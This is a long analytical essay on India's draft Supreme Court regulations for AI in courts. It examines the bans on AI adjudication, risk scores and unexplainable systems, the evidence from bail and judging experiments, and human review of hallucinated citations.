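The opening paragraphs of the Supreme Court's July ruling in *Pooja Ramesh Singh* give the court's own reasons for wanting a human to decide cases. The judges wrote that the courts had absorbed earlier technologies without difficulty, but that AI is "an alternative to our own thinking, reasoning and even decision making". They warned that people find comfort in delegation, and that judges who habitually delegate their thinking may lose the capacity to tell right from wrong, which comes from disciplined training and lived experience. They therefore declared "total and absolute control over adjudication" and resolved to adopt AI in aid of it.

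They cite no evidence that this loss has begun. But if they are right about the danger, their own committee's draft has a problem, because the safeguard in clause (c) depends on a judge who can evaluate the machine's advice independently, and constant advice would erode that ability. Tanveen Singh, a lawyer whom Jagran interviewed, has a related worry that blind reliance on AI analysis could reduce the diversity of judges' thinking. If thousands of judges picked up the same bad habit from one tool, it could affect the law itself rather than a single courtroom.

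Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that an AI judge is undesirable in principle, however good the technology becomes. Even a system that accurately predicted how a good judge would decide would do so through correlations between such things as patterns of syntax in legal texts, so the losing party would get the right result without anyone having weighed the case.

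Posner also argues that models write plausible legal arguments, but that it is unclear whether these reflect how the model reached its answer. Posner concedes that judges' published reasoning can also differ from how they actually reach decisions, but thinks this makes matters worse for AI, since models learn from the published reasoning and have no access to how the judges actually decided. Posner would still want a person to decide when a case could go either way, "so we can argue about it".

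The most practical reason for the ban is accountability. Under regulation 8, an officer who decides a case with AI's help is solely responsible for the decision, and cannot offer as an excuse that the system hallucinated or was too opaque to understand. If AI decided the case, no officer would be responsible in this way. The argument would be stronger if judges faced consequences more often than they did in the guarantee dispute.

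AI advice could also give private companies influence over the law. Ho and Martin note that a model's answers reflect its developer's undisclosed choices about training and design, so a judge who treats the model as neutral gives that developer some power to interpret the law. Those choices can greatly affect the advice. Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, gave several models identical scenarios in which a party might do better to break a contract and pay damages than to perform it. One model recommended breach 3.9% of the time and another 100%. The models were advising a party rather than judging a case, but a court that bought one would also acquire its approach to contract law.

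Some lawyers would restrict AI more than the draft does. Eklavya Dwivedi, who practises in the Supreme Court, told Supreme Court Observer that AI "should have no role to play" in judicial outcomes, but saw no danger in using it to schedule hearings. In Jagran, Amar Gupta of the law firm JSA distinguished between finding old rulings and building judicial reasoning from them. Under either view, the judge in the eviction suit could use AI for the summary but not for the steps after it. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) rejects the use of language models to interpret even a single term in a contract or statute, and concludes that the models "are not yet fit for use in judicial chambers".

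### The case for a larger role

The strongest argument against the ban is delay in the courts. More than 56 million cases are pending, and many people must wait years to use their right to a human judge. Someone with a claim over an unpaid bill might reasonably prefer a machine's ruling next week, with an appeal to a judge, to a judge's ruling in 2036. The draft would not let a court offer that choice. Private arbitration may offer it first. Posner's lecture mentions AI platforms, including one from the American Arbitration Association, that promise much faster and cheaper decisions, and the draft would not apply to them.

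Courts can gain some speed while leaving decisions to human judges. The best evidence comes from Pakistan, whose courts share India's colonial common-law origins. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built JudgeGPT, an AI assistant that draws on Pakistani statutes and rulings. They randomly divided 1,559 trial judges in 118 courts into three groups. One group received the assistant and training in how to use it, another received the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the control group took only the general course.

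Judges with the specific training used the tool about four times as much as those with the general course. Districts with more of these judges also resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3% of the average district's total. Appeals fell slightly, which suggests that the extra decisions were no worse, though an appeal rate is a rough measure of quality. Judges still made every decision, but opinions from judges with access to the tool contained more text that a classifier attributed to AI.

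A 6.3% gain would be welcome in India but small compared with the backlog. No experiment on this scale has tested AI that decides cases itself, so it is unknown whether that would do much better. Some delays, such as those caused by lawyers' adjournments and missing witnesses, would remain even if AI decided the cases.

Human judges are also inconsistent and can decide two cases with the same facts differently. A single model that applied the same rule to both would remove that unfairness, but any error it made would affect every court that used it.

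The technology is improving quickly. Ho and Martin report that the leading model scores nearly 89% on LegalBench, a broad test of legal reasoning. In a blind comparison, contract law professors preferred AI answers to those of fellow professors about 75% of the time. They rated 3.5% of the AI answers harmful, compared with nearly 40% of one professor's answers. Specialised legal products have a worse record. In an earlier evaluation that Ho co-wrote, leading AI research tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. In another test, a Westlaw tool meant to list every federal crime invented 121 statutory provisions.

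These results make it harder to defend the ban by arguing that AI is bad at law. That objection will probably weaken as models improve, but the arguments about legitimacy and accountability would apply even to a perfect model. South Korea has already moved further towards specialised advice. Its Supreme Court is developing a language model for sentencing, trained on internal court data, at a cost of more than $7 million. India could build such a model under the draft if a judge evaluated each recommendation and the Appropriate Authority approved any use of personal data in training.

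### What happens when models decide cases

Several experiments have compared language models with human judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated an earlier study of 31 American federal judges with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The judges and GPT-4o each decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The case had four versions, which varied in whether the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent.

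The judges responded to sympathy. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and ignored sympathy, much as law students had in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model decide more like a judge, but none worked. In the lecture, Posner described another experiment, in which human judges and AI models decided which jurisdiction's law should govern a dispute. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes made errors of fact or law, while the models applied the governing rules with complete consistency and no mistakes.

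Posner and Saran see the judges' flexibility as a strength. In a passage quoted by the American bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton, they argue that human judges can depart from rules that would produce bad outcomes. They add that GPT-4o decided like the students, so it must be a worse judge than the professionals unless students are better judges too. They assume that the professionals were right to be swayed by sympathy. Sympathy can lead a judge to correct a harsh rule, but judges may also feel more of it for defendants who resemble them, which is a serious problem in a country divided by caste and religion.

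Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, studied the same tension on a much larger scale. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions on short fictional cases. People balanced the rule against the justice of the particular case, whereas the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice. The models' answers also varied far less than people's.

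The models became somewhat less rigid when Katz and Zamir asked them to predict what a judge would decide rather than decide the case themselves. The Indian draft bans outcome prediction but allows advice on the outcome, so a court that obeyed it would have to use the more rigid kind of prompt. The rigidity would matter most where Indian law gives judges wide discretion, as it does in sentencing.

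Studies of judgment writing give conflicting results. In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025), respondents scored judgments drafted by chatbots and by human experts, and gave the chatbots higher scores on the main measures. Claude 3 did best, and respondents often mistook its judgments for human work. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The examiners found "cardinal errors" of legal logic and procedure, and would have disqualified one AI-written judgment outright. A second model also graded the papers, and its marks differed substantially from the examiners'.

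The Polish examiners complained that such a text "looks legitimate until you read it carefully", which may explain some of the difference. The Indian respondents were scoring qualities such as comprehensiveness, which language models excel at, whereas the Polish examiners were deciding whether a candidate was fit to be a judge. The Polish result is the more useful warning for a judge who is considering whether to sign an AI draft.

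Courts decide many legal questions by applying a standard, such as what a reasonable person would do, rather than a strict rule. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026) describes a study by Christopher Buccafusco, Emily Wenger and Nirav Patel that tested whether chatbots judge reasonableness as people do. The chatbots performed well in some areas but showed worrying trends in others.

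All of these decision experiments used short or simulated cases, and most used models that have since been replaced by stronger ones, so the competence results are probably out of date. It is not yet known whether newer models are as rigid, but Indian courts could test this themselves. Regulation 36 provides for testing AI in a controlled environment and bars the use of test output in real decisions. A High Court could run several hundred closed eviction suits through a model and compare the results with what its judges decided and what happened on appeal.

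### The European Union and UNESCO

Supreme Court Observer contrasts the draft with the European Union's AI Act, which classifies many judicial uses of AI as high-risk and regulates them instead of banning them. The contrast is fair for risk scores, which the draft bans from courts altogether, but misleading for deciding cases, because both texts allow AI to assist a judge and require a human to make the final decision.

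The Act's high-risk category covers AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. Developers of such systems must manage risks, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. Purely administrative tools, such as software that anonymises judgments, fall outside the category. An explanatory recital adds that AI may support judges but should not replace them, and that the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity".

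The European rules are in one respect more cautious about legal research. They can treat a tool that interprets case law for a judge as high-risk from the outset, while the Indian draft lists legal research among its ordinary permitted uses and leaves the level of scrutiny largely to the approving body. The Act's high-risk duties were originally set to start on 2 August 2026, but the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date for this category to 2 December 2027.

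UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published non-binding guidelines on AI in courts and tribunals in December 2025. Like India's draft, they treat AI as an aid and leave responsibility for decisions with human judges. India's draft would turn much the same principle into enforceable rules. That makes its loose wording a more serious problem, because a litigant who challenged a judgment under clause (b) would have to show that the judge relied on AI and nothing else.

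## The bans on risk scores, behaviour prediction and unexplainable systems

Regulation 20 makes no exceptions to its bans on risk scores (clause (d)), unexplainable systems (clause (e)) and behaviour prediction (clause (f)). Fairly good evidence supports caution about risk scores, though nearly all of it comes from the United States, where many courts use them when deciding whom to release before trial. Depending on how a court reads the definition of explainability, clause (e) bans either every chatbot or none.

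### The scope of clauses (d) and (f)

Clause (d) of the Supreme Court of India's draft prohibits risk scoring "for any purpose in Court processes", including to assess flight risk, reoffending, bail eligibility, and the credibility of parties or witnesses. The draft defines risk scoring as using AI to give an individual a number or category that "purports to estimate" the probability of some future behaviour, such as committing an offence or failing to appear in court. The ban therefore covers a tool even if its predictions are inaccurate.

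The last example, witness credibility, does not fit the definition, because it concerns the truth of testimony about past events rather than future behaviour. Bail eligibility fits only partly. A court could read the examples as widening the definition, or it could hold that a credibility score is not risk scoring. The drafters clearly meant to ban credibility scores, and a few more words in the definition would settle the question.

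Clause (f) covers predictions that come without a number, such as a chatbot's remark that an accused person seems likely to flee. It applies to predictions about parties, accused persons, witnesses and lawyers, and this breadth may cause problems. Read literally, it would stop a scheduling tool from predicting which lawyers will ask for an adjournment. When a woman asks for a protection order against her violent husband, it would also stop the court from using AI to estimate whether he will attack again.

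### How a pretrial risk score works

The best-studied score is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions give to judges. Its developers reviewed past cases for factors that might go with missed court dates and new crimes, according to the Access to Justice Lab's *Dane County PSA DMF RCT Interim Report*. They then gave each factor a weight. The weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard statistical method, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of the research on risk scores, explain. For the risk of absconding, the method fits an equation of this form to the past cases:

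log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability that a person will abscond. Each x is a fact about the person, such as whether they have missed a court date (1 for yes, 0 for no), and each b is the weight of that fact. The PSA's developers rounded the weights to whole numbers, so scoring a new case means adding up points.

The PSA uses a person's age and eight facts about their criminal history, but not race or gender. It produces a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of failing to appear in court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a flag for the risk of violence. A second formula, which each jurisdiction adjusts to its own priorities, turns these into a recommendation to release the person or to set conditions. Somebody must therefore decide what score counts as high. A low threshold flags more of the people who would miss court, but also more of those who would have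 appeared, and statistics cannot determine the right balance.

A simple points-based tool may fall outside the ban, because the draft defines AI as a "machine-based system that infers, learns, and generates" predictions from data. A clerk could add up the same points on a printed form and get the same number as a computer. A court that used the form could argue that it had not used AI, even though the accused would be no better off.

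A risk score that is right 70% of the time can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose 1,000 accused people are waiting for a bail decision, and 100 of them would abscond if released. If the score is right about 70% of those who would abscond and 70% of those who would return, it flags 70 of the first group and 30% of the other 900, which is 270 people. Of the 340 people flagged, 270 would have come back to court.

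So nearly four in five of the flagged people would return, even though the score is right 70% of the time. This happens because people who would return greatly outnumber those who would not, so a modest error rate among them produces many errors. Releasing everyone would be right 90% of the time. The score is still informative, since 21% of the flagged people would abscond, compared with 4.5% of the 660 whom it did not flag.

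Real tools are, if anything, slightly worse than the invented score. Researchers usually measure them by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a tool ranks a randomly chosen person who absconds above a randomly chosen person who does not. A coin toss would have an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. One systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, while the invented score would have an AUC of at least 0.70.

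### Why a score cannot be fair in every sense

Suppose a court uses the same score for two communities of 1,000 accused people each, and people in Group B abscond more often, perhaps because more of them live far from the court.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would abscond | 100 | 300 |
| Would return | 900 | 700 |
| Flagged, and would abscond | 70 | 210 |
| Flagged, but would return | 270 | 210 |
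| Share of returners whom the score flags | 30% | 30% |
| Share of flagged people who would abscond | 21% | 50% |

The score wrongly flags 30% of the returners in each group, so the error rates are equal. But a flag is much less reliable for Group A, so a judge who treats all flagged people alike will detain many members of Group A on weak evidence.

The developers could try to make a flag equally reliable for both groups. For 50% of flags in Group A to be correct while still flagging 70 absconders, the score could flag only 70 of the group's 900 returners, or 7.8%. It would still flag 30% of returners in Group B, so a returner in Group B would be almost four times as likely to be falsely flagged as one in Group A.

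This conflict does not come from careless design. Let p be the share of a group who would abscond, t the share of absconders whom the score flags, and f the share of returners whom it flags. The reliability of a flag, r, is then:

r = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

If r and t are the same for two groups but their underlying rates, p, differ, then f must also differ unless the score never flags anyone who would return to court. Whoever buys a score must therefore decide which kind of unfairness to accept.

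The argument over COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, made this problem famous. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants in a Florida county who had not reoffended, the tool had labelled Black people high-risk about twice as often as white people. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Each was right by its own measure of fairness, and the dispute led researchers to work out which definitions of fairness are compatible.

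The underlying rates are also uncertain. Most studies count a new arrest or conviction as reoffending, so a community the police watch more closely will look more dangerous than it is. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that missed court dates are a better measure because they depend less on how many officers patrol an area.

### The evidence from American courts

The strongest evidence in favour of scores comes from a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review. Kleinberg's team trained a machine learning model on past bail cases and simulated what would have happened if courts had followed it. The data had a gap, because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if free. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) treats this gap as a basic problem for any bail model, because part of the model's training data has no right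 answer. Courts had assigned cases at random to strict and lenient judges, so Kleinberg's team could use the behaviour of people whom lenient judges released as some indication of how similar people in jail would have behaved.

In the simulation, using the model could have cut crime, measured mainly as missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Racial disparities could have fallen at the same time. The judges had released defendants with a 75% predicted risk nearly as often as those with a 48% risk. They gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of minor offences and jailing low-risk people accused of serious ones.

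Trials in working courts are better evidence, because real judges do not simply follow a model. Researchers ran a trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The court official who decided on bail could see the PSA and its recommendation in a random half of first hearings, and decided without them in the other half.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the score changed decisions without measurably changing what happened afterwards. Among people with a new-crime score of 5 out of 6, the share released without having to deposit money fell from 58% to 45% when officials saw the score. New criminal activity followed in 28% of cases with the score and 27% of those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The score also made no significant difference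 to missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

Danser and colleagues suggest two likely reasons. The PSA did not sort people well in Dane County, where those with high scores for non-appearance missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores. Bail also seemed to have little effect on behaviour, as they estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave if released without payment but behave if they had to post bail.

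That 5% figure points to a weakness in risk scores generally. A score estimates what a person will do if released without conditions, but a judge needs to know what difference bail or detention would make. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) points out that two people can have the same risk even though bail would change the behaviour of only one of them. Imai, Shin and colleagues propose a framework that would account for this, but have not built a working tool.

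*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, a September 2025 paper by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, further analysed the Dane County data to compare judges' accuracy with and without the score. It used interim data on 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. Judges who saw the score misjudged people about as often as those who did not. Following the score alone would have led to harsher decisions than the judges made and more needless cash bail, particularly for non-white people. Llama 3, an open language model given the same facts, was also harsher than the judges.

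How much this matters depends on how one weighs needless cash bail against releasing someone who is then arrested. Ben-Michael and colleagues found the judges clearly preferable to the score alone if the first error is at least 1.78 times as bad as the second. Below that ratio the results were inconclusive, and the score was not clearly better at any ratio they tested. They describe their results as an illustration of a statistical method, so the final report is stronger evidence of what the trial achieved.

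In a sister trial of the PSA in Utah, judges made the first bail decision from paper files, without a hearing, and were harsher than the PSA. Imai and colleagues report that judges set cash bail although the PSA would have recommended release in 52.7% of all cases decided without the score, compared with 46.1% of those decided with it. The PSA thus seems to have moved strict judges towards release, whereas in Dane County its recommendations tended to be harsher than the judges' decisions. Whether the Utah decisions were better overall depends on the weight given to crime, money bail and needless detention.

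Dane County announced that it would provide the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020 (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*). The final report, which found no benefit, came out four years later. The Indian draft would avoid that mistake, since no court could adopt a score and study it afterwards.

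### Bail and bias in India

Bail errors can do serious harm in India, where undertrials (prisoners awaiting or undergoing trial) make up more than 75% of the prison population, according to Srivastava, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *IBPS*. Many come from poor families. Slow trials also raise this share, so it does not by itself prove that judges refuse bail too often. But it does mean that someone wrongly flagged as a risk could be held for a long time before a verdict.

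Srivastava and colleagues built an AI system to help with these decisions, using 150,430 High Court bail judgments. It predicts whether a court will grant bail and writes out legal reasons. Unlike the PSA, it learns only from judges' decisions, because a bail judgment cannot record whether the accused later came back to court. It therefore learns to imitate judges, including any mistakes they make regularly. The system would not meet the draft's definition of risk scoring, though it does assess "bail eligibility", one of the examples in clause (d). The ban on outcome prediction in regulation 16 would cover it more clearly.

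A model's imitation of judges is a serious concern if those judges treat communities differently. Girhepuje, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Are Models Trained on Indian Legal Data Fair?*, trained a simple model to predict bail from Hindi court documents. They found a demographic parity gap of 0.237 between features associated with Hindus and those associated with Muslims, where zero would mean equal treatment. This measure compares how often the model gives each group the favourable result, whether or not the predictions are right. The gap is large enough to rule out using such a model without much more testing, but it comes from one early model and does not show how a current one would behave.

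Research on caste in language models is less consistent. *FairI Tales* (2025) tested several models on general judgment tasks and found bias against Dalit and Chamar identities, which belong to historically oppressed castes, and in favour of Brahmins. The models were also biased against tribal identities and people from Bihar and some other regions. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reviews Indian studies of hiring with conflicting results. In one, models shortlisted people with dominant-caste names more often, but in another, swapping the names in interview transcripts had no significant effect.

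None of those caste studies tested decisions in court. A bias in a chatbot's answers about stereotypes may or may not affect how it assesses a bail application, and small changes in a prompt can alter the result. Few Indian cases involve tribal and remote caste groups, according to *InSaAF* (2024), so a model trained on Indian legal data may work best for the majority.

Points-based scores and language models can also become biased in different ways. The PSA never receives a person's name, so caste or religion could affect its score only indirectly, for instance if the police arrest members of one community more readily. A language model given the whole case file is also given the surname, the village and the father's occupation. Deleting "caste" and "religion" would help little, because an Indian surname often reveals both.

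Regulation 6 also forbids any AI that perpetuates, amplifies or introduces bias on grounds including caste and religion, and regulation 14 prohibits systems trained on "demonstrably biased datasets". A strict reading of regulation 14 would rule out almost any large collection of Indian court records or internet text. The rule would be more workable if it limited how much a tool's measured results could differ between groups, which a court could check before approving the tool.

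### A flat ban or regulated use

Judges in Indian bail hearings already predict behaviour. They typically consider whether the accused might flee, tamper with evidence or threaten witnesses, but nobody routinely measures how often these predictions are wrong. With a risk score, researchers can calculate the error rate and a defence lawyer can challenge it. Banning risk scores leaves judges to make the same predictions in a way that is harder to examine.

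One American study cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi estimates that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Another American study, of 62 judges who could override an algorithm, found that some did better than its recommendations. The less successful judges were much more likely to jail people with an address in another state, although an out-of-state address predicted misconduct only weakly. A similar habit among Indian judges would hurt migrant workers, and nobody would notice it without data.

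But the evidence from practice supports this argument only weakly. In the Dane County trial, officials received a well-funded score with a published method, and outcomes did not improve. Reviews of other studies found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of the studies in one review had a serious risk of bias. India would start with less data, because it has no comparable record linking bail decisions to later court appearances. A score imported from Wisconsin would be even worse, because its weights reflect American defendants, police and courts.

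The case for the ban is therefore strong when a score would help to keep someone in prison, but weaker when it would only help to get someone out. In the invented example, 95.5% of the people whom the score did not flag would have returned to court. A High Court could use a list of these people solely to decide which undertrials should get an early bail review, while everyone else kept their place in the queue. Judges might come to hold absence from the list against the accused. A randomised trial could measure whether this happened, and could be stopped if it did.

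The draft would prevent such a trial. It would probably prevent even a harmless preliminary study in which a court calculated scores for closed cases without showing them to any judge. Controlled testing under regulation 36 would not be exempt, because the ban covers risk scoring "for any purpose". Outside researchers could still build scores, but they would need court records to test them. The Supreme Court's AI Committee would have little new Indian evidence when it reviewed the regulations.

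A better rule would ban risk scores from live decisions for now and expressly permit research on closed cases, with results broken down by caste, religion and sex. It would also require courts to count how many people on bail fail to appear. That count needs no AI and would give the first measure of how well judges predict flight. It would not show how many prisoners could safely have been released, which is harder to measure and matters more to undertrials.

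### Explanations that a litigant can follow

Clause (e) could affect nearly every modern AI tool. The draft defines explainability as a system's ability to give an account of the "reasoning, factors, weightings, and process" behind a particular output. The judge, staff member or litigant who receives the account must be able to understand it without specialist technical knowledge. A "black box" typically uses deep learning, the technique behind language models, and its logic cannot be explained by identifiable rules or factors.

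The PSA would pass this test easily. In Utah, the judge receives the scores, the value of each of the nine inputs, the past events behind those values and the resulting recommendation. A defendant could check the arithmetic and point out that a listed conviction belongs to somebody else. COMPAS might fail because its maker publishes little about how it works, although studies suggest that its formula is fairly simple too. Clause (d) of the draft rules therefore bans outright the kind of AI that is easiest to explain.

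Language models are much harder to assess. On a loose reading of the definition, they all pass, because any chatbot can produce a clear account of its reasoning on request, and the definition does not expressly require the account to be true. The Llama 3 experiment shows why that is a weakness. The prompt, printed in the longer preprint of the paper by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), asked the model to answer 0 for release or 1 for cash bail, and then to give a detailed explanation. The model therefore produced its decision before it wrote any reasons, so the reasons could be sensible and still have played no part in the decision.

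Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which is an improvement because a judge can look for errors in it. But the written steps can leave out something that influenced the answer, such as a surname.

On a strict reading, the account must describe what happened inside the system, and no large language model can meet that requirement. Interpretability researchers, who study how models produce their outputs, can identify some of the concepts and steps behind an answer, but as of late 2026 they cannot give a complete and reliable account of why a large model wrote one sentence rather than another. The demand for "weightings" is especially hard to meet. A language model has billions of numerical weights, and none corresponds to a fact such as a previous conviction. If a litigant asked how much that conviction had counted, the model might reply "about 40%", but that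 figure would be generated text rather than a measurement of the conviction's effect.

The strict reading would also ban much of what the draft permits elsewhere. Clause (e) applies to any court process that "may materially affect" rights or liberty, which covers almost every hearing. Regulation 19 permits AI to translate pleadings, transcribe testimony and find precedents. Modern tools for these tasks rely on deep learning, and none can produce a full explanation of why its output contains one word rather than another. If an AI transcript turns "I did not sign" into "I did sign", the error may decide the case, but the system cannot produce an explanation useful to a litigant.

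Regulation 7 is less strict than clause (e). It calls for "high standards" of transparency and provides that opaque systems shall face heightened scrutiny and "be restricted in high-risk applications" affecting liberty or lawful rights. Restricting a system normally means allowing it under conditions, whereas clause (e) forbids it. Regulation 8 also seems to imply some use of black boxes, since it bars officers from blaming one for a bad decision. In a conflict, the absolute wording of regulation 20 should prevail, but regulation 7(3) would then have little effect in the cases it mentions.

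DSCI's *Brief on Draft Regulations for Use of AI in Courts, 2026* (2026), from an Indian data security industry body, gives two accounts of the draft's rule on black boxes. One passage describes them as subject to "heightened restrictions", while another lists them as prohibited wherever they may affect liberty or legal rights. The draft adds to the confusion by not defining "High-Risk AI Tools", for which Regulation 46 requires suppliers to provide explainability documents.

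The drafters could solve most of this by requiring explanations only where nobody can check the output directly. A judge can look up a precedent, and a bilingual officer can compare a translation with the original, so explaining the model's inner workings would add little. But nobody can verify a prediction about someone's future on the day of the hearing. Sentencing advice, which clause (c) permits, is also hard to check because there is no original to compare it with.

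For advice of that kind, a court could require a test instead of the model's own explanation. Officials would run the same case through the tool several times, changing one fact each time, such as the previous conviction, the amount stolen or the surname. If the recommended sentence rose from three years to five when a Brahmin surname became a Dalit one, any litigant would understand the result. The test would not explain everything about the model, but its evidence would not depend on the model's own account. The draft's impact assessment must already evaluate "mechanisms for explainability", so the Appropriate Authority could add such a test to the standard form.

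## Human review of AI output

The Supreme Court of India's draft relies mainly on human review to guard against bad AI output. The reviewer is responsible for the result but may skip the check after writing down a reason. How well this safeguard works depends on how often AI tools are wrong and how often a busy reviewer notices the errors.

### The reviewer's duties

The draft calls this arrangement "human-in-the-loop". Regulation 3 defines it as a process in which AI output undergoes "mandatory human review, supervision and verification" and a human always keeps the final decision and the responsibility. Regulation 12(2) makes it compulsory for uses that carry higher risks to liberty, lawful rights or the integrity of judicial outcomes. It also requires "independent oversight" of these uses, but does not specify who would provide it or how high the risk must be.

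Regulation 8(3) applies to every use of AI. It treats AI output as advice and requires "reasonable care" to verify its accuracy before anyone relies on it. For a citation, reasonable care could mean finding the case in a law report, finding the quoted passage, or reading the judgment to see whether it supports the point. Finding the case alone would not have exposed the invented quotations from *Everest Kento* and *Canara Bank* in the guarantee dispute.

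The Designated Officer is a judge or court official whom the Appropriate Authority names to supervise, verify and take responsibility for a particular tool. Regulation 19 requires this officer to review AI transcripts of court proceedings and certify that they are accurate. If a court complex had 20 courtrooms and each recorded four hours of testimony a day, a single officer would have 80 hours of audio to check daily. The draft sets no limit on how much one officer may certify, so a court could formally comply by having an officer sign transcripts that nobody had compared with the recordings.

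Under regulation 40, the supervising officer has "full discretion to accept, modify, or reject" AI output on matters in their charge. This protects officers who change or reject output from a tool their superiors favour. However, officers need not record which outputs they changed. A simple log of changes would at least let the AI Secretariat notice when an officer accepts every output, which may mean that the tool is excellent or that the officer has stopped reading the output.

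Regulation 8(1) makes officers solely accountable for their AI-assisted decisions, but it rules out hallucination and opacity as excuses only when the result is a "palpably incorrect, illegal, or harmful decision". "Palpably" means obviously, so an officer might still blame hallucination for a subtle mistake, where that excuse is most believable.

Responsibility may also fall on someone who had no chance to check the AI's output. If a registry official certifies a faulty AI transcript and a judge relies on it to convict, the official is responsible for the use of the tool, but the judge alone is accountable for the conviction. The judge could have found the error only by listening to the recording.

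### Two ways to skip verification

The first exception in regulation 8(3) lets the officer responsible for a tool "dispense with the requirement of verification" for reasons recorded in writing. Nobody else has to read or approve the reasons, and the parties need not be told of the decision. The draft does not limit the exception to emergencies, so an overworked judge could give lack of time as the reason in almost any case.

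Other parts of the draft seem to rule out most uses of this exception. Regulation 20 requires a human in the loop for any AI role in adjudication or sentencing, and no authority may relax this requirement. The draft's definition of human-in-the-loop includes verification. Regulation 19 also requires checks on transcripts and translations, and requires nominated officers to supervise and verify legal research. A careful lawyer could conclude from these provisions that an officer may waive verification only for minor tasks. But regulation 8(3) does not state this limit, and a judge in a hurry may miss it by reading only that regulation.

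The waiver is also hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's zero-tolerance policy on fake precedents. That policy covers judges as well as lawyers who "cite, refer to, or rely on such material", the news agency ANI reported in *SC Sets Aside NCLT Order Over AI-Generated Fake Citations* (2026). A judge who waived verification could follow the draft's procedure exactly and still produce a void order, and the written reasons for the waiver would be evidence that the judge had chosen not to verify the material.

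Even a judge who checks AI output with reasonable care can breach the ruling, because it depends on the result rather than the judge's effort. In a conflict, the ruling would prevail because Article 141 of the Constitution makes the law declared by the Supreme Court binding on all courts, and regulation 54 preserves judges' constitutional obligations. The waiver would therefore protect neither the order nor the judge, and the litigants would have to go through a rehearing.

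The draft came out a month before the ruling, which may explain the mismatch. The AI Committee could fix the mismatch by excluding legal authorities, quotations and evidence from the waiver. Judges could still use the waiver for low-stakes help, such as a rough chronology for planning a hearing.

The second exception covers tools that courts use exclusively for administrative work. If the AI Secretariat certifies that such a tool has "established reliability", all its outputs count as verified without individual checks. This is sensible for a program that calculates thousands of court fees, since checking each one by hand would undo the benefit of automation. But the draft sets no accuracy standard, required tests or expiry date for the certificate.

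Administrative errors can also deprive people of their rights. The draft defines administrative work to include checking new filings for defects and issuing summonses. A tool that wrongly rejects a petition could make someone miss a filing deadline, and a summons sent to an old address could lead to a judgment against a person who never heard of the case. Testimony transcripts fall outside the exemption because the draft classes the recording of evidence as adjudicatory. Regulation 19 requires human review of every output before any action when AI is used to detect fraud in administrative processes. That specific rule should override the exemption, but the draft does not say so.

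### An order with 40 citations

Suppose that 2% of the citations an AI tool supplies are false, and a judge's order contains 40 citations from the tool. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 40 are genuine is 0.98^40, or about 45%, so the order has about a 55% chance of containing at least one false citation.

Now suppose a reviewer catches nine in ten of the fakes. The share of false citations falls from 2% to 0.2%, and the chance that at least one remains falls to about 8%. In general, if e is the tool's error rate, c is the share of errors that the reviewer catches and n is the number of citations, the chance of at least one remaining error is:

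P = 1 − (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

A court that issued 1,000 such orders a year would have about 77 void ones, or roughly 8%. To bring the risk of a void order below 1%, the reviewer would have to catch nearly 99% of the fakes, which is hard for someone working through a long list late in the day.

Real errors tend to cluster on legal points where the tool has little information. In the guarantee dispute, all six authorities at issue were defective. Clustering means that fewer orders contain a fake than if errors were independent, and that a reviewer who finds one has good reason to check the rest. Reviewers' failures also cluster, since someone who skips the check misses every error.

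### How often legal AI tools are wrong

The best-known error rates explain the early alarm, but they are old and a poor guide to current products. A 2024 study of questions about American federal court cases found hallucination rates from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026). Commercial research tools had lower rates, from 17% to 33%, in the later evaluation that Ho co-wrote.

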